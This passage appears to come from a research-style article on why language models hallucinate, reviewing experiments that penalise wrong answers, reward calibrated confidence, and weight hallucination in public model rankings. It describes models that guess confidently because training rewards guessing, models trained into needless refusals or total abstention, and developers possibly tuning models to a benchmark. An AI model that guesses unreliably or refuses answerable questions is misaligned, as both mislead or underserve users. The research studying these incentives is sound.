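| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Example chains only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

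All four models trained with the full two-stage recipe improved on both tests, while those trained with only one stage mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues also found that calibration improved in one model trained with both stages and worsened in three trained with only one.

However, accuracy does not measure hallucination. R1 could give more right answers and also more wrong ones, as o3 did, which may be why Li and Ng reached the opposite conclusion about R1. The groups also differ in more than the recipe, since most of the models with the full recipe are major products trained for general use, while several of the others are research models trained mainly on mathematics. Yao and colleagues trained none of the models and acknowledge that a controlled comparison is still needed.

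They also report that the models with incomplete recipes lost internal information about their own uncertainty, but this result looks unreliable because the table of probe accuracies probably contains the wrong numbers. Nine of its ten figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, and one is 15.5%, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no prediction.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of the full recipe as still debated. The recipe is unlikely to explain why o3 hallucinated more than o1, because an incomplete recipe tends to lower accuracy and o3 was more accurate than o1.

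### More reasoning in the same model

Comparing a model with itself at different levels of reasoning effort removes the differences in training. The results are mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning of one open model, s1.1, after 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With longer reasoning, it solved more problems, but it abstained less often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems, and its abstention did not improve on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent trend when they changed its reasoning effort setting.

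Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, found the opposite in another open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They asked models about more than 60,000 invented names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", so any description of them was a hallucination. When the questions were worded as if the thing existed, GPT-OSS-20B invented an answer in 63% of cases at low reasoning effort and 46% at medium effort, averaged over six sets of questions. They suggest that the extra reasoning text may help a model recall what it knows.

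The improvement may be overstated, because Jung and Gonen counted only responses that reached a final answer. At medium and high effort, the model often ran out of space first. If this tended to happen on questions where it would have hallucinated, the measured hallucination rate would be too low.

They also report that reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones overall, but they compared models from different families. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest hallucination rates in most categories.

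For newer commercial models, effort made little difference in *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a simulated world whose true state is known.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Low | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| High | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| Maximum | not tested | 8.1% |

Claude's increase was much smaller than the doubling between o1 and o3, and it came mostly from questions about cause and effect. Its hallucination rate on those questions rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at maximum effort. On questions about what it could perceive, its rate fell from 2.8% to 1.0% at high effort, then rose again at maximum effort.

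### Later reasoning models

The rise in hallucination that began with o3 did not continue in OpenAI's next reasoning model, which suggests that reasoning does not inevitably lead to more hallucination. With web search, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made false claims about a third as often as o3 on typical ChatGPT requests. On SimpleQA without search, it answered 40% of questions wrong, compared with 51% for o3, and answered more questions correctly.

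The small models changed even more. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both wrote out a chain of thought, and they answered about the same number of questions correctly in OpenAI's own tests on SimpleQA. But GPT-5-mini declined to answer about half of the questions and made a third as many errors as o4-mini.

Reasoning models tested in 2026 differ widely in how cautiously they answer. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4% on AA-Omniscience when Artificial Analysis ran it at high reasoning effort. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, quotes 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the earlier version of the test, with Claude Opus 4.8 in between at 36%.

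The blog also describes giving DeepSeek V4 Pro and the more cautious GLM-5.2 a programming task with contradictory requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for about 7,700 tokens and produced code that could not work. GLM-5.2 used about 800 tokens and pointed out the contradiction. A single prompt is weak evidence, but it illustrates that longer reasoning is not necessarily more careful.

### Whether reasoning or its reward is to blame

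The evidence favours the training reward over the amount of reasoning as the explanation. Two sets of results, from Shi and colleagues and from the comparison of Tülu 3's training stages, isolate the effect of rewarding only correct answers. In both, the models abstained less. Rewarding "I don't know" on a tenth of the problems largely reversed the effect in three of the four models that Shi and colleagues trained. Changing only the amount of reasoning had small or inconsistent effects.

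Longer reasoning chains probably cause some hallucinations themselves, especially when a model builds on an early mistake. But the chemistry experiment greatly reduced false claims without shortening the chains, which suggests that the problem also depends on what training rewards. R1's additions to summaries are a partial exception, because they were mostly true and a reward that discourages abstention does not obviously explain them.

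This explanation is still an inference for o3. OpenAI has not published how it rewarded abstention when it trained o1, o3 or GPT-5, and the controlled experiments used much smaller models and mostly mathematical problems. Still, the PersonQA results match what such a reward would produce, with more correct answers, a larger increase in wrong ones, and hardly any abstentions.

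## What happens when wrong answers are penalised

If models guess because training and grading reward it, penalising wrong answers should make them guess less. Researchers have tested this since 2025 by training copies of the same small model with different rewards. There is also a less controlled test in the market, where a widely followed ranking of AI models has counted hallucinations since around the start of 2026.

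### The same model trained with two rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison. They trained two copies each of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. One copy gained a point for a correct answer and lost a point for anything else, including "I don't know", which is equivalent to binary grading. The other copy was scored the same way, except that it got zero for abstaining.

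The table shows results per 100 closed-book questions, averaged over CRAG and three collections that the models had not trained on. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, penalty for errors | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
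| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, penalty for errors | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The binary reward produced the pattern that OpenAI saw in o3, with more correct answers, a larger increase in wrong ones and almost no abstentions. Compared with the binary reward, the penalty removed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also reduced correct answers by about 6 per 100 for Llama and 10 per 100 for Qwen. The models therefore avoided roughly six or seven errors for each correct answer lost. When they could also read retrieved documents, they avoided only three to four.

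The caution carried over to unfamiliar questions, but its effect on correct answers varied. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Llama's wrong answers fell from 83.6 to 16.0 per 100 questions, but its correct answers halved, from 16.4 to 8.2. On school mathematics, which is very different from the training questions, a Llama model trained with the penalty made fewer errors than the original model (12.7% against 16.3%) and solved slightly more problems.

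Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The next table gives Llama's results on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
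| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Each increase in the reward produced more abstentions and fewer errors. The last increase removed about 6 correct answers and fewer than 4 wrong ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since the answers it removed should have been 50–75% likely to be right.

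This is strong evidence that rewards can cause guessing, because only the reward changed and the model's behaviour changed with it. But the evidence comes from small models and doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic train theirs.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also keep answering every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is:

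*reward = c − (q − c)²*

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from 1950 that forecasters still use.

A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is:

*p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²*

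The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 30%. Claiming 100% confidence gives an expected reward of −0.40, the same as guessing when a wrong answer loses one point. Claiming 30% gives 0.09, and claiming 0% gives zero, the same as abstaining.

The remaining term, *p*², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also gives the model an incentive to offer its best answer. Some other measures of calibration would remove that incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the 30% answer would have an expected reward of about −0.31 even with honest confidence. The model could earn zero instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

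Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on the binary reward. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

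| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration gap | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

After binary training, the model got 37% of the questions wrong and had a calibration gap of 37 points, as it would if it reported near-certainty on every answer. RLCR almost closed that gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On other subjects, including SimpleQA, it halved the gap left by binary training, but the remaining average error of 21 points is still large. Sometimes the model assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

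The reward mattered more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained with a binary reward to analyse its uncertainty, the gap on the training task shrank only from 37 points to 34.

RLCR does not by itself reduce the number of wrong answers. The trained model still got 38% of the questions wrong, and a person or program has to decide which answers to ignore.

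### A score that covers every penalty

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its probability of being correct is above *t*. Up to a constant factor, the matching rewards are 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. A program shows the answer whenever the model's stated confidence *q* is above *t*.

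If every value of *t* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a correct answer earns *q* − *q*²/2 on average and a wrong one earns −*q*²/2. Doubling both gives the RLCR reward. Training with this reward in effect grades the model at all penalties at once, so the developer does not have to choose one.

Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On 100 very hard competition problems, the model scored 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after binary training. It also gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 79% after binary training and 71% for GPT-5.

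The same model was then tested on SimpleQA without any training on factual questions. The corresponding figure was 70%, up from 56% for the original model but below GPT-5's 84%. The trained model's accuracy was only 5.8%. If a program had withheld every answer with a confidence below 50%, the original model would still have given at least 79 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the trained one between 40 and 46. Mathematical training thus reduced the small model's confident errors on factual questions, but many remained.

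### Following a penalty stated in the prompt

An open rubric is harder to satisfy because the model must adjust how often it abstains when the prompt changes the penalty. Wu and colleagues tried to train this behaviour directly, but their model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often when guessing carried no penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO scores each attempt at a question by subtracting the average reward across several attempts, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose half of the attempts abstain, for a reward of 0, and the other half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each abstention scores +1 and each error −1. With a penalty of 9, the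 average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the scores are the same and the size of the penalty has no effect. Most groups of attempts contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the model had little chance to learn what the threshold meant.

He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, a wrong answer at a 99% threshold carries a penalty of 99 points, so a few such questions could dominate training. They therefore multiplied all rewards at high thresholds by a small factor, which does not change the confidence level at which answering becomes worthwhile. They introduced this reduction gradually, because applying it in full from the start left the model unable to distinguish the thresholds.

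A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with a method called RLEC responded to the stated threshold. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at 90%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the requested 90%. Moon's finding that small models ignore stated thresholds therefore reflects how developers had trained them and need not be a permanent limit.

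RLEC also caused little loss of ability. When the prompt allowed guessing, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC answered 64.1% of all questions correctly, compared with 64.0% after binary training.

The method was much less successful on closed-book facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the larger model's accuracy on attempted questions fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 37 points, about the same as after binary training. On AA-Omniscience, the shortfall was 21 points, down from 27. The model abstained more, which reduced its losses, but it would still have scored better on both tests by never answering.

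He and colleagues point out that errors on such tests often come from missing knowledge, so better judgement can correct fewer of them. But a model that recognised its ignorance could still have abstained. The training data may be part of the reason, since they consisted of mathematics problems and questions with supplied paragraphs, like those Damani and colleagues had used. Neither kind teaches a model to recognise which facts it has memorised.

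### When training makes a model too cautious

Rewarding a model for abstaining can reduce its wrong answers, but it can also teach the model to stop answering altogether. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same reward made Granite 3.3 2B, a smaller model from IBM, abstain on every question.

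Further training cannot easily undo this, because the model does not change when all its attempts earn the same reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies this kind of collapse. The medical researchers' study had the opposite problem on open-ended questions. The models so rarely said "I don't know" that there were almost no abstentions to reward during training, and hallucination did not fall.

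*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that changes during training. The reward is larger for questions the model is unlikely to answer correctly, and shrinks when the model abstains too often overall. *KARL* (2026) reports that methods that explicitly reward abstention, such as TruthRL, reduce hallucinations but still lead to needless refusals and lower accuracy. Developers can evidently train a model to guess less, but they have to tune the reward to the model and accept some loss of correct answers.

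### A public index that counts hallucinations

Kalai and colleagues predicted that developers would respond if the main rankings penalised errors. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it likewise blamed grading that does not penalise guessing.

Around the start of 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, accuracy on the test and the hallucination rate each made up 6.25% of version 4.0. By version 5.0.1, current in late 2026, the company had raised the weight of accuracy to 10% and lowered that of the hallucination rate to 5%, which increased the test's total weight from 12.5% to 15%.

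The first weighting could lower a model's score for answering more questions correctly. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which means about 40 wrong answers and 6 abstentions or partial answers per 100 questions. Suppose it had correctly answered one of the questions on which it abstained. Its accuracy would have risen by one point, but its hallucination rate would have risen by two, because the same number of wrong answers would have been divided by fewer questions not answered correctly. Its index score would therefore have fallen slightly. Doubling the weight of accuracy relative to hallucination roughly cancels this effect for such a model.

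Most of the index still gives no credit for admitting ignorance. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts only correct answers and has twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest example of a leading model that guesses much less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (30 September 2026) compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the original AA-Omniscience questions. The first two rows below come from that article, and the others are calculated from them.

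| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 63 |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Abstained or partly correct | 42.5 | 18.1 |
| Score with no penalty | 50 | 63 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 27.5 | 6.3 |

Artificial Analysis reports net scores of 42 and 43, which differ slightly from the calculated scores because of rounding. Astra is clearly ahead with no penalty for errors, the two are nearly level at a penalty of 1, and Argon is far ahead at a penalty of 3. The ranking reverses at a penalty of about 1.1.

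Astra answered about 24 more questions per 100 than Argon, getting 13 right and 11 wrong. Someone settling a pub argument might welcome those extra answers, but a pharmacist probably would not. Even Argon would score below zero at a penalty of 9, although 87% of its answers were right. The prompts did not state these penalties, so Astra might do better than the table suggests if they did.

Argon's caution also lowered its accuracy, which was five points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had given about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Argon gave about 14 fewer, so it avoided nearly three errors for each correct answer lost. Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, so it seems unlikely that it knew less. It probably withheld some answers that it could have given correctly, as the models in the TruthRL experiment did.

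The index gave Google some reward for this. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* shows that Argon and Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3.2, the version in use at Argon's launch. If that version kept the original weights, Argon gained about 2.3 points over Astra from its lower hallucination rate and lost 0.8 from its lower accuracy. Without AA-Omniscience, Astra would probably have been ahead. Under the version 5.0.1 weights, the gain would be 1.8 points and the loss 1.3, and guessing would raise the index of a model with Argon's scores only when the guess was more than about 54% likely to be right.

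### Why Argon's rate later fell to 4%

Artificial Analysis gives Argon a hallucination rate of 4% on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, down from 15%, and does not explain the fall. Argon was not among the top three on net score, and third place scored 46, so Argon's accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It therefore gave only two to four wrong answers per 100 questions.

Removing easy questions could not have caused this, but the new and corrected questions or the new grader might have. Such changes matter most for a model that makes few errors. If 4 of Argon's 7.5 errors per 100 came from faulty reference answers or from hedged replies that the old grader marked wrong, fixing them would have halved its rate, but the same correction would hardly change a rate of 40 per 100. Google could also have updated the model in the meantime, since Argon was available only to selected users at launch.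 To separate these causes, someone would have to grade Argon's old answers with the new grader and run the current model on the old questions.

For the same reason, the fall from 15% to 4% is not good evidence that Argon became more cautious. The drop from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% to Argon's 15% is good evidence of greater caution, because both models were tested on the original questions.

### Tests that give no credit for hallucinated work

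In some newer tests of professional work, a model fails the whole task if it hallucinates. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. The model writes the kind of documents a lawyer might deliver, and three judges mark them against a list of criteria. The score for a task is normally the share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion, but it is zero if the work contains a material hallucination.

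Another test, MLCR-AA, uses long medical records. At least two of three judges must find the model's answer complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

These rules discourage a model from padding good work with doubtful details, but they do less to encourage abstention. If a legal task requires a date that the model cannot find, omitting the date fails a criterion and earns no points, so the model loses nothing by inventing one. Partial credit for marking the date as missing would remove the incentive to invent it. Artificial Analysis also reports both tests separately from its main index, so they have less influence on a model's headline rank.

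### Whether the index changed the models

The timing is consistent with the prediction that developers respond to rankings. The hallucination rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, when the index first counted it, to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% for Argon. OpenAI's rate also fell, from 86% for GPT-5.5 to 51% for Astra.

But nobody can observe what Google would have done without the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out more than seven months before Argon, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's developers had at most about two months to react to the new weights, though they could have reacted to AA-Omniscience itself a little earlier. Google may also have wanted more cautious models for its business customers, or adopted training methods like TruthRL for its own reasons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on model training, and most of its other sections cover misuse and loss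 of control. No one has established that Google changed its reward for abstaining, let alone that it did so because of a ranking.

Google could have tuned its models to this test, whose prompt invites models to abstain. Memorised questions are an unlikely explanation, because Artificial Analysis found that net scores on its public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. That comparison cannot show whether Argon would be equally cautious when a user's question does not mention abstaining.

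Developers other than Google have also achieved low rates. Before Argon's release, Artificial Analysis had measured 17% for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 25% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Other developers' models were scored on the same index, yet some, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, still usually guessed when they lacked the answer.
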